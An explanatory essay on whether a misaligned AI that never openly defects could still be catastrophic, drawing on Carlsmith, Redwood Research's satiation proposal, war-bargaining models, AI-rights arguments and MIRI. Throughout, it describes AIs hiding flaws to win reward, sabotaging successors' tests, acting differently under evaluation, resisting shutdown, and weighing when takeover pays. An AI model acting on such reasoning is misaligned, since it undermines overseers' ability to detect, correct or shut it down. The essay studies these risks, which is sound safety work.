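# Would a misaligned AI that never defects openly still be catastrophic?

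## What does it mean for a misaligned AI never to defect openly?

A misaligned AI is a system with goals or dispositions that its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. In many accounts of how such a system could cause a catastrophe, it eventually seizes resources, resists shutdown and takes control of human affairs. But a misaligned system might also do its job for decades without doing any of these things, and it is much less clear whether that would be safe.

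Ordinary training can produce misalignment. Developers adjust a model until its output does well on some mathematical objective, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such objectives often capture only part of what developers want. For instance, a company may train a model to predict the next word in a text while hoping for a product that gives accurate and helpful answers. Later stages of training often use graders, people or other AI models that score the system's work. The system could learn to care about the score as well as the work.

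Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI to run its purchasing. The AI compares suppliers, negotiates prices, places orders and writes a monthly report, all better than the staff who did it before. It also cares about getting high scores from its graders, though nobody intended this. ("Cares about" here describes a steady tendency in the AI's choices and implies nothing about feelings.) Good purchasing earns good scores, so the two aims usually lead to the same choices, but they differ in small matters. When two suppliers look equally good under company policy, the AI picks the one whose savings will show up in the month that the graders examine. It also writes reports that are easy to score highly. A manager who checked these choices would see no reason to forbid any of them.

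An AI defects openly when it does something that people recognise at the time as turning against those it serves. A company's purchasing AI would defect openly if it moved company money into accounts only it could reach, or locked the managers out of the ordering system when they tried to replace it. Takeover means AI systems gaining control over people's affairs against their will, by force, fraud or sabotage.

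The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses different terms for similar ideas in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*. He says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting correction or misrepresenting its motives. If this happens on a large enough scale and nobody corrects it, rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, which he calls "loss of control". He prefers this term to "takeover", which suggests a single coordinated effort, because many systems could go rogue separately and for different ends. His central cases are flagrant, meaning that practically everyone involved would know as events unfolded that things had gone badly wrong.

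An AI that never defects openly falls outside those central cases. Whether people could still lose control to it depends partly on what control means. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) follows the International AI Safety Report in defining loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A purchasing AI that answers every query and obeys every instruction does not obviously fit this definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Carlsmith does not count voluntary transfers of power as loss of control, but he grants that they can still turn out badly. He also complains that writers on alignment have too often conflated the problem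 of stopping AIs from seeking power in unintended ways with the problem of making sure that things go well when AIs hold power they never improperly sought.

An AI could also avoid defecting openly by never getting caught. It might falsify invoices or, inside an AI company, tamper with the training of its own successor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a misaligned agent could also sabotage the tests that would expose that successor, so that each generation inherits the misalignment of the one that built it. Such hidden wrongdoing is a grave risk, but better monitoring is at least the right kind of remedy, because the problem is one of detection. The disagreement about peaceful coexistence centres on a more puzzling case, in which an AI quietly favours its own aims within permitted conduct. If the purchasing AI did this, there would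 be no breach for an auditor to find, even with a complete log of its decisions.

Carlsmith concedes that the line between persuasion and manipulation gets tricky, and suggests that it is often enough to prevent behaviour that users or designers would have strongly rejected after a bit of reflection. Suppose the purchasing AI writes a memo recommending that managers let it sign larger contracts. Every statement in the memo is true, but the AI has arranged them in the order most likely to persuade. By Carlsmith's standard, whether the memo is permissible depends on whether the managers would strongly object if they learned how the AI composed it.

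### Four reasons an AI might never defect

In a later essay, Carlsmith treats going rogue as a choice between an AI's best rogue option and its best alternative. He gives the example of an employee who thinks she has about a 50% chance of successfully hacking her company's payment system. She would get roughly $10 million and a life on the run if she succeeded, but might face the police if she failed. Her decision depends on how happy she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. The same comparison gives four reasons why a misaligned AI might never defect.

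A misaligned AI may never defect openly because it couldn't succeed. A purchasing AI that wants high scores has no useful way to rebel if the payment system rejects any transfer without two human signatures and the AI can reach nothing else. An AI may also have too little time. In Carlsmith's example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may be unable to benefit from extra computing power, even if hacking into some would help in principle.

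An AI with a fair chance of success may still hold back because the consequences of failure would be too severe. The strength of this deterrence depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to be caught. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research report that automated monitors at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that staff read about 50 of them. Because staff read so few, most of the deterrent effect depends on the software.

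Or the AI may be content with what it has. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, discusses almost exactly the purchasing AI's quirk. If an AI wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score, developers can easily grant that. The post compares this wish to hunger, which is hardly an "aligned" motive but is compatible with being a good person so long as people can eat without lying or stealing. A goal that a finite amount of success can satisfy is called satiable, and much of the optimistic case depends on the AI's goals being of this kind.

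The AI may also get more and more of what it wants by doing its job. Suppose the purchasing AI wants as many high scores as it can get. Departments adopt it because it does good work, and each new department gives it more tasks and therefore more scores. Defection would put those future scores at risk. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* similarly describes influence-seeking systems that, early on, gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless.

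Carlsmith's framework also includes a restraint he calls inhibition. An AI may decline to lie or steal even when doing so would benefit it. Developers want this restraint, so an AI that has it is to that extent aligned. Inhibition can coexist with any of the four reasons.

While nothing changes, an observer could not tell these systems apart by their conduct. Changes in circumstance would separate them.

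| Why the purchasing AI has not defected | The company gives it far more access | Monitoring lapses | Managers withdraw its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could not succeed | It may now defect | No change while it still lacks a route | It complies because it has no choice |
| Failure would cost too much | No change while it still expects detection | It may now defect | It complies, unless it has little left to lose |
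| It is content | Little change | Little change | It complies if the high scores continue |
| Good service brings it more and more | It keeps working well and keeps expanding | Little change at first | Its reason to cooperate weakens, and it may resist |

Contentment restrains an AI only if it believes that the scores will keep coming, a condition the table leaves out. Redwood Research lists disbelief in the developers' promises among the ways its proposal could fail. Growing capability also weakens some of these restraints faster than others. Carlsmith points out that if an AI could take over very easily, by many different routes, it would no longer need to worry about failure and could probably find a route that avoided its inhibitions. It would then have enough reason to take over if it preferred having power even slightly to its best alternative.

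A real system could have several of these reasons at once, and current tests are poor at telling them apart. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that developers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

### Willing to yield, or never asked

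Carlsmith imagines a dictator who hands control of his military to an AI general. If the general refuses to give control back when the dictator asks, it has gone rogue. But if the dictator never asks, the general could serve for thirty years without defecting, and nobody would know whether it would have given control back.

An AI can go its whole history without defecting and still not be disposed to yield, because a disposition to yield concerns what it would do if people withdrew its powers, even if they never do. A purchasing AI with that disposition would give its replacement the passwords, the supplier contacts and the half-finished contracts. One that has simply never been asked to hand these over might do the same or might stall, and ten years of excellent purchasing would not show which.

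Carlsmith's earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives two examples of people with clean records. A person sent out for coffee does not consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the plan at once if it came up. A sociopath who feels no guilt may never have thought of robbing an elderly neighbour, but would do it if the idea occurred to him.

Managers can test whether an AI is willing to give up authority by taking some away from time to time and watching what happens. These drills are worth running, but an AI that cares about scores may yield in a drill because yielding scores well. *What failure looks like* makes the general point that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Compliance over one department's budget is also weak evidence that a system would comply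 when everything it wants is at stake. Christiano pictures military leaders who have no reason to doubt that they are in command until the day they issue an order to their automated forces and find that it has no effect.

### Power that customers hand over

A commercially successful AI might never have a reason to defect. If it wants access, authority or more work, it doesn't need to seize them when customers offer them. Carlsmith places loss-of-control scenarios on a spectrum by how much of their power the rogue AIs received without rogue behaviour and how much they seized. At one extreme, people hand control of companies, governments, courts and militaries to AIs before any AI goes rogue. An AI that never defects would hold only the power it had been granted.

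Programmers already show this habit on a small scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, reject only 3% of its individual requests for permission. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about command-line instructions, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Users are more selective about larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that long-standing users grant the agent more autonomy than newcomers do. Because agents are still rare outside software development, these habits may not carry over to purchasing departments, let alone governments.

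These figures could arise even if the AI wanted nothing. People hand over authority because checking every step takes time, and competition pushes them to save it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Once machines do most of a process, the remaining human steps limit its speed, and a firm that keeps them falls behind rivals that don't. At the leading AI companies, people still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, though Pistillo and colleagues expect that some of this may soon pass to AI agents too.

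### The optimistic thesis and the reply

According to the optimistic thesis, an AI whose unintended goals are limited or take few resources to satisfy could live alongside people indefinitely, because it has little to gain from turning on them and a good deal to lose. Redwood Research defends a more cautious version. It hopes that satisfying such goals would keep AIs cooperative through a critical period, but does not expect this to last once they are vastly more powerful than humanity.

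People could lose their influence without any AI openly taking it. AI systems that never visibly turn on anyone could come to control more and more resources and make more and more decisions, until people can no longer direct their future or change the values that govern it. Some researchers call this process gradual disempowerment. If nobody could then reverse the loss, a condition known as lock-in, it might count as an existential catastrophe, which is a permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential, even if everyone lived comfortably.

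## Why might a misaligned AI prefer coexistence to takeover?

A misaligned AI would be easiest to live with if its developers could cheaply give it what it wants. Redwood Research proposes that developers do this for as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control, and calls the idea satiation. Stable societies similarly try to make sure that nobody has to steal to eat.

The proposal reworks a story by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, *Without Specific Countermeasures*. An AI called Alex wants reward, the number that a training process assigns to each piece of its behaviour, and it sometimes hides flaws in its work to get more. The developers can penalise only the flaws they catch, so each round of training makes Alex better at hiding them, until the developers see no misbehaviour. Eventually Alex becomes confident enough to seize permanent control.

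In Redwood Research's version, the developers learn early on what Alex wants and give it the maximum reward after every task, unless they catch it subverting them. They give up very little by doing this, because Alex wants them to compute a training update using a reward of 1 but doesn't care whether anyone uses the updated model. They can therefore compute the update without applying it to the model they deploy. Redwood Research concedes that a real AI is unlikely to want something so convenient.

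Other preferences would be much harder to satisfy. If an AI wanted to influence the model that does a company's most important work, the developers could grant this only by giving up some control. An AI that valued reward only as a means to long-term power would be no easier to satisfy. Developers also can't reliably satisfy a preference about distant places or the far future, because they don't control what happens there.

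### Finding a payment that satisfies the AI

Redwood Research suggests finding the right payment by experiment. Developers take a task from the AI's normal work and choose a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for an AI that they catch misbehaving. They then offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, which has a 99% chance of giving it what it wants most among the things developers can easily provide and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. The developers adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent.

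Suppose the purchasing AI values scores in direct proportion to their size, from 0 to 100. It would prefer a 99% chance of 100 to a guaranteed 90, but it would be indifferent between that chance and a guaranteed 99. The developers would learn that a score of 99 gives the AI 99% of the value of the best outcome they can easily provide. They would repeat the experiment on other kinds of task, since an AI might want different things when it writes code and when it chats. In ordinary use, they would give it the satisfying score for each task, plus a small bonus for good work.

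If the AI kept choosing the gamble no matter how large the guaranteed payment was, the developers could pay it by lottery. An AI that behaved would have at least a 99% chance of the maximum payment, rising towards 100% with the quality of its work, while an AI caught subverting the developers would have no chance.

The experiment has to be honest, so the developers must actually give the AI what they offer. This means the experiment can't test some preferences. If an AI wanted the company to store its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for ever, the company could only store them or not, so it couldn't test offers of different sizes. An AI might also hide what it wants for fear of disapproval. When Redwood Research tried the procedure on a Claude model, the model mostly denied wanting anything.

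### When would takeover look better?

Whether payment keeps the peace depends on what the AI could get by other means. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI and a failed attempt be worth 0. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth p on average. If it cooperates and the developers keep their promise, it gets some amount u, between 0 and 1. If they break their promise, it gets 0. An AI that trusts them with probability c therefore expects u × c from cooperation, and it attempts takeover only if

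p > u × c.

The AI's takeover threshold is u × c. The table shows how much it varies for an AI that is 90% confident the developers will keep their word.

| What cooperation gives the AI | u | Takeover threshold when c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything it wants | 0.99 | 0.891 |
| A tenth of what takeover would bring | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| A billionth of what takeover would bring | 0.000000001 | 0.0000000009 |

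An AI in the first row would pass up a takeover with an 85% chance of success. An AI in the second row would be tempted by a 10% chance. An AI in the last row, such as one that wanted to fill the galaxy with paperclips, would accept a one-in-a-billion chance if nothing else restrained it.

Satiation moves an AI up the table, but it can't raise the threshold above c. An AI that trusts its developers with probability 0.9 and gets everything it wants would still attempt a takeover that was 95% likely to succeed. With complete trust and u at 0.99, the threshold is 0.99, so an AI that was certain of success would still attempt a takeover. If an AI cannot fail, payment protects people only when cooperation already gives the AI everything it wants and the AI has no doubt that this will continue.

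Fear of failure raises the threshold, because u measures where cooperation falls between failure and success. Suppose an AI has complete trust in its developers and gets 10 units of value from cooperation, 20 from takeover and none from a failed attempt. Cooperation is halfway between failure and success, so the threshold is 0.5. If failure is instead worth −20 units, cooperation is three quarters of the way from failure to success, and the threshold rises to 0.75. A dislike of lying or stealing also raises the threshold, because it makes even a successful takeover worth less to the AI.

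Redwood Research identifies three ways in which satiation could fail, each of which changes one of these quantities. The AI may have other unintended wants that are hard to satisfy, which lowers u. It may be very confident of success, which raises p. This confidence could be mistaken, since current AIs do seem prone to attempting problems that are too hard for them. Finally, it may not believe that the developers will give it what it wants, which lowers c. Developers have so much power over an AI's beliefs that it has reason to doubt even its memories of them doing so in the past. It could also stop trusting them if it thought they would soon no longer need its cooperation.

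Hard-to-satisfy wants are a particular problem because the pricing experiment cannot reveal them. It shows that a payment is worth 99% as much to the AI as the best *cheap* thing on offer. But if the AI also wants the galaxy, the same payment may be worth a billionth of what takeover would bring, and the AI could still make exactly the same choices in the experiment.

Satisfying the wants that are cheap to satisfy could make a misaligned AI behave worse. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose motives are 90% of this kind and 10% ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the cheap ones, the ambitious ones would drive most of its behaviour, although it would still hate to get caught and lose its payments. Similarly, people who fundamentally oppose their government have more time to organise a rebellion when they no longer have to struggle for food. Developers would therefore need good evidence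 that nearly all of an AI's unintended wants are cheap to satisfy, and would have to worry about whether that stays true as it becomes more capable.

Guaranteeing an AI's reward might also make it lazy. If the prospect of reward keeps it working after its code has failed the tests ten times, it may give up sooner once the reward is guaranteed. Further training might restore its effort, but perhaps only by making it care about reward so much that rewards that are easy to provide no longer satisfy it.

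Redwood Research still thinks the proposal could be worth these risks for AIs that are too weak to take over but do important research that people struggle to check. It compares them to a hungry dog, which works well for a trainer who is watching it and controls the food, but is much less useful out of the trainer's sight or near a spilled bag of dog food. An AI that wants high scores may do sloppy safety research if that is enough to get them. If it also wants to help, guaranteeing the scores could free it to concentrate on the work.

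### Why settle instead of fighting?

An AI that wants far more than its developers can easily provide might still prefer a settlement to a fight. Some optimists argue this from nature, where powerful creatures with conflicting interests rarely fight until one side is gone. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone, and the monkeys help them find rodents. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them, and ignore plankton. The optimists grant that greater capability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people. But it would also make it easier to avoid them or work with them, so we can't predict from capability alone which the AI would choose.

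These examples are less reassuring than they look. People have little use for most of the places where jellyfish and plankton live, but in the rainforests, where they wanted the land, they wiped out many species without hostility. Some of the peaceful relationships also closely resemble farming. An AI that kept humans the way beekeepers keep bees would have no reason to attack them, but it would decide how they lived.

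A more precise argument for settlement comes from the study of war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a 1995 model by the political scientist James Fearon. In the model, two sides want shares of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys some of the resources and the winner takes the rest.

Suppose an AI and humanity each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources they are fighting over. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the resources to each side, while a peaceful division leaves all of them to share. Both sides would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4, so the AI's share could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If the AI's chance of winning were only 30%, fighting would be worth 0.24 to the AI and 0.56 to humanity, and the AI's share could be between 0.24 and 0.44. In both cases the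 range of possible bargains is 0.2 wide, which equals the fraction the war would destroy.

The two sides don't need to share any values to reach such a bargain. An AI that wants only paperclips could work for wages and spend them on paperclips, while its employer got useful work. On this view, developers might only have to make sure that an AI does better by trading with people than by fighting them, instead of solving the very hard problem of giving it exactly human values.

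But a bargain that both sides prefer to war could still be terrible for people. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of what the two sides are fighting over. People would accept as little as about 1% of the total to avoid fighting, and the AI would concede at most about 2%. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power partly because the model is of little use for such lopsided conflicts, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. People also can't bargain over a threat they don't know about. An AI that stood to gain from secretly releasing a pathogen might be unable to ask for concessions in return for holding back without exposing its plan.

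Evenly matched sides can still end up fighting if they disagree about who would win. If an AI puts its chance of winning at 80%, people put theirs at 90%, and fighting would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, then the AI will demand at least 64% of the total and people at least 72%. No division can satisfy both. Goldstein considers such disagreement especially likely between people and AIs, because nobody has fought such a war, AI capabilities are hard to measure, and many people may assume that AIs will always be docile and so put their own chance of winning at 100%.

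### Giving AIs something to lose

Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it, which can retrain or delete it at will. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that this pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that expects to be replaced has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down.

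In their model, each side can either attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. For people, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it does nothing. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by doing nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration and acknowledge that other plausible payoffs would produce a different game. They focus on the prisoner's dilemma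 partly because it is the hardest kind of game to escape.

Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects deletion. A legal right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either, because it would benefit the AI at its owner's expense. People would be tempted to withdraw that right later, and the AI would know this.

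No court could enforce a contract in which the two sides agreed never to attack each other. If the AI broke it and won, there would be no courts left and perhaps nobody left to bring a lawsuit. But a court can enforce a smaller contract, such as one for a single vaccine, and the two sides can make a series of these. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each party. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

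The total value of trade depends on how much the parties care about the future. If each trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would still be the better choice. Even when trade is worth more than attacking, it doesn't guarantee peace in this model. Each side must also expect peace from the other, because the best response to an attack is still to attack.

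Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have it for longer than many expect. Even an AI that did everything better than people might find its own time so valuable that it paid them to do the less valuable work. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, gives people a reason to hope for some paid work, but doesn't guarantee that it would pay enough to live on.

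Salib and Goldstein intend their argument to apply to moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of defeating people but would run a serious risk by trying. With legal rights, such an AI could lawfully keep acquiring computing power and might not stay moderately powerful. Redwood Research sees one advantage of satiation as giving ambitious AIs no right to outcompete people in the economy.

### Would the bargain last?

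A bargain between near equals may not hold once one side becomes much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one of them can't be trusted to honour it later. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power can explain several kinds of war, including preventive wars, in which a declining power attacks before its rival grows stronger.

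For example, suppose people and an AI divide a pot worth 1 every year for three years. In the first year, each side would have a 50% chance of winning a war, but from the second year on, the AI's chance would be 95%. A war would destroy a fifth of each remaining year's pot and give the winner the rest.

If people fight at once, they can expect 0.4 a year, or 1.2 over three years. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most the whole pot, worth 1, in the first year. In each later year it needs to offer only 0.04, because that is all they could then expect from fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to them, so they do better by attacking immediately. Sharing evenly for all three years would have given each side 1.5. The AI would gain by promising to share if people believed it, but after the first year it would have no reason to keep the promise.

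If people attacked at once, they would probably do so by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an AI that saw this coming might strike first. Goldstein expects such shifts in power because AIs improve as companies spend more on training them, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may increasingly help to improve their successors. Some of the obvious bargains would shift power further. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people would weaken their own position if they allowed it to improve itself.

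Slowing the shift in power would help prevent conflict, because two sides can often adjust their bargain when power changes gradually. Goldstein therefore recommends capping increases in AI capabilities. But the risk of early conflict also depends on whether people notice the shift and see it as a threat. An AI that expects to grow stronger without alarming anyone has a good reason to wait, and it may behave perfectly while it waits.

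In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider a young AI that people could still shut down. The AI offers people a large share of the universe if they let it become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. The researchers advise refusing. They think human honour is a peculiar product of evolution, because a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than honesty only when it is useful. They doubt that AI training would produce the same trait. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its promise, because people could no longer punish it.

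The young AI might be sincere, but it may not feel bound by its promise once it becomes superintelligent, much as few adults feel bound by promises they made at the age of four. People also have no way to check whether it will keep its promise. MIRI's researchers have shown that computer programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Their program FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two superintelligences might be able to cooperate in a similar way, but people can't read a young AI well enough to predict how its superintelligent successor would choose.

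Satiation avoids part of this difficulty because the developers make the promises, and the AI only has to find cooperation worthwhile for the time being. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals, and Redwood Research accepts that satiation would probably not restrain AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, so they agree more than their titles suggest. Both disagree more with optimists who expect peace to last even after AIs become much stronger than people.

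Those optimists rely on law and reputation. They expect a world of many AIs that trade with each other as well as with people. If some of them seized human property, the others might fear for their own, since every AI will eventually have to live alongside more capable successors. This would give AIs a reason to protect the weak, much as working people support rules that protect the old. Salib and Goldstein add that law can coordinate behaviour even when it can't compel it, because it lets each party predict what the others will do.

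History suggests that such protection can be selective. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* cites European colonists who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. Any damage to the colonists' reputation wasn't enough to stop them. The powerful can keep their promises to one another while robbing outsiders, provided that everyone can tell who the outsiders are. AIs could easily tell people from obsolete AIs, so the protection would depend on whether they chose to treat the two alike.

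The optimists have another argument that doesn't rely on AIs keeping promises. A modern state could easily defeat hunter-gatherers, but most people have no reason to want that, because hunter-gatherers don't stand in their way. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's governments, anyone who disliked their policies would have a motive to oppose them. As people lose influence over the economy, the argument goes, AIs will find it easier to harm them but have less reason to. However, hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to people who wanted it. And if the argument is right, AIs would leave people in peace because people no longer had the power to get in their way.

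## Would limited goals stay limited in a very capable AI?

The hope for coexistence rests largely on AIs wanting only a limited amount of something. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that a very capable AI would have such limited wants. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI with many wants will probably have at least one that can never be satisfied. They add that even an AI with a single modest want would never be quite sure it had succeeded, and that if it wanted to protect something for ever, it could always use better defences.

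### One insatiable want among many

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that adding one insatiable desire to a set of satiable ones makes the whole set insatiable. People's desire for oxygen, for example, is satiable. Divers whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people on land don't hoard oxygen canisters. Yet they would probably take an easy chance to become much richer or do a great deal of good, however much they already had or had done. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to be numerous and messy, so at least one will probably be hard or impossible to satisfy fully. The AI would then want the rest of the universe's resources for that goal, even if one nuclear power plant could supply all the others.

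A commenter in the online debate *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026) gives a reason to expect that limited goals would not stay limited. An AI would have no further use for resources only if it were indifferent to everything it could do with them. Such indifference would be unusual, because a single reason to prefer one option would give the AI a use for more resources. Values also extend to entirely new situations. For example, people who discovered that they lived in a computer simulation would start to care about the world outside it, if only to make sure that nobody switched the computer off.

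This argument shows that the AI would prefer more resources to fewer, but not how strongly. Suppose an AI values n paperclips at n/(n + 1). Every extra paperclip adds some value, so the AI is insatiable, but the total value never reaches 1. Since 99 paperclips are worth 0.99 to it, it would gamble them all on winning a galaxy's worth only if its chance of winning were above 99%. An AI that valued every paperclip equally would accept far worse odds.

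So the danger depends on how fast an insatiable want grows as the AI gains resources. A want that grew in proportion to those resources could be trivial from day to day and still outweigh every other want once a galaxy was at stake. The more wants an AI has, the more likely it is that one of them grows like this.

An AI's other goals might hold it back. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people don't use up every resource on Earth partly because this would conflict with their other goals, such as preserving biodiversity. A messy set of goals could restrain an AI in a similar way. But the essay accepts that we can't count on this, since an AI might want only an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch, and none of these goals would conflict with using up resources.

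### Never quite certain

Even these purchases might never satisfy the AI, because any of them could be fake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general argument in his book *Superintelligence*, using the example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI might have hallucinated making them, so it might always expect to do better by checking again and building more machinery to check with.

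Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to any outcome in which the car is red and 0 to any other. After painting the car, it is 99.9% sure that it succeeded, so stopping has an expected value of 0.999. Seizing a nearby factory to make sensors and spare paint could make it 99.99% sure, raising the expected value to 0.9999. A maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected value, so it would seize the factory even for this small gain. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, makes the general point that if for every plan there is a slightly better one that uses a little more energy, the AI will use all the energy in the universe.

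The conclusion assumes that the AI loses nothing by using resources. This AI values only the colour of the car, so it would give up anything else for the slightest improvement. But it can never gain more than 0.001, however grand its plans, because that is all the doubt it has left. A penalty for using resources would stop it if the penalty were slightly larger than that.

| Change to the example | Expected value if the AI stops | Expected value if it seizes the factory | What it does |
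|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.9999 | Seizes the factory |
| The extra effort costs 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.9989 | Stops |
| There is a 1% chance that people fight back and repaint the car | 0.999 | 0.990 | Stops |
| A second car is waiting, and the delay would reduce its value by 1% | 1.998 | 1.989 | Moves on to the second car |
| Only the car's colour at noon matters, and noon has passed | 0.999 | 0.999 | Has nothing to gain |
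| Any chance above 99% is good enough | Good enough | Good enough | Could do either |

A discount rate makes later success worth less than earlier success. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would only delay the milk. An objection in the essay on over-verification is that the AI might fetch the milk first and then convert the Earth into computers to confirm that it had done so.

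A goal with a fixed deadline is safer. If the AI has to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing it does afterwards can change whether it succeeded, though an AI that wanted certainty for its own sake could still go on checking. A goal that repeats may be safe too. If an AI has to make ten million paperclips every year, seizing the Earth's resources to recount this year's batch might provoke people to resist or cause a geological disaster. Either could ruin next year's production, and according to the essay, each is more likely than a mistake that survives thousands of recounts.

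These replies don't cover every AI. Nobody chooses an unintended goal, so it may have no deadline. Seizing the factory may also take less effort and carry less risk as the AI becomes more capable, and an AI that could do it with neither might still do it for the last 0.001 of certainty. But that gain is so small that almost anything else the AI cared about would outweigh it. The person who opened the 2026 debate said that current models don't pursue certainty like this, though others doubted that more capable ones would show the same restraint.

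### Keeping something safe for ever

If the AI wants the car to *stay* red, it will want to defend the car. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that gathers matter and builds defences in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now. Such remote threats are almost irrelevant to an AI that discounts the future even modestly. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, a loss in 1,000 years matters only about 0.004% as much as a loss today.

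Ordinary threats are harder to dismiss. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people will repaint the car. It then has only about a 37% chance of staying red for a century. Perfect defences would raise this by 63 percentage points, and a small penalty for effort wouldn't outweigh a gain that large. The purchasing AI would face the same problem if it wanted its record of high scores to survive for ever, because the company that keeps the record is also the most likely to delete it.

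This makes the defence argument stronger than the certainty argument, but only for AIs that want something to last. An AI that wants a good score for this month's report has nothing to guard once the month is over. Even an AI that wants to keep its record might not need to fight for it, because it could ask for backups or recommend a supplier that keeps good archives.

### Settling for good enough

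The last row of the table describes a satisficer, an agent that looks for an outcome that is good enough rather than the best one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong questioned whether this makes an AI safe. His example is an AI with a target of nine expected paperclips, which is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. If it can modify itself, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach the target. Because a satisficer sometimes settles for less than the best option, this change can't lower the expected number of paperclips unless others punish the AI for it. Making the change may also be simpler than working out a plan.

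A commenter who was asked why a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser described a case in which it couldn't reach its target as it was. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, he offers her ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. As a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target. She therefore has a reason to turn herself into a maximiser before the coin toss.

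Other commenters objected that this depends on how Armstrong wrote the AI's goal. His satisficer compares the average over all possible outcomes with its target, so it would accept one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of getting 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the average is ten. If we instead capped the value of each outcome at nine before taking the average, the gamble would be practically worthless. Sally would also have no reason to change, because ten paperclips would count as nine and she would expect 8.5 either way.

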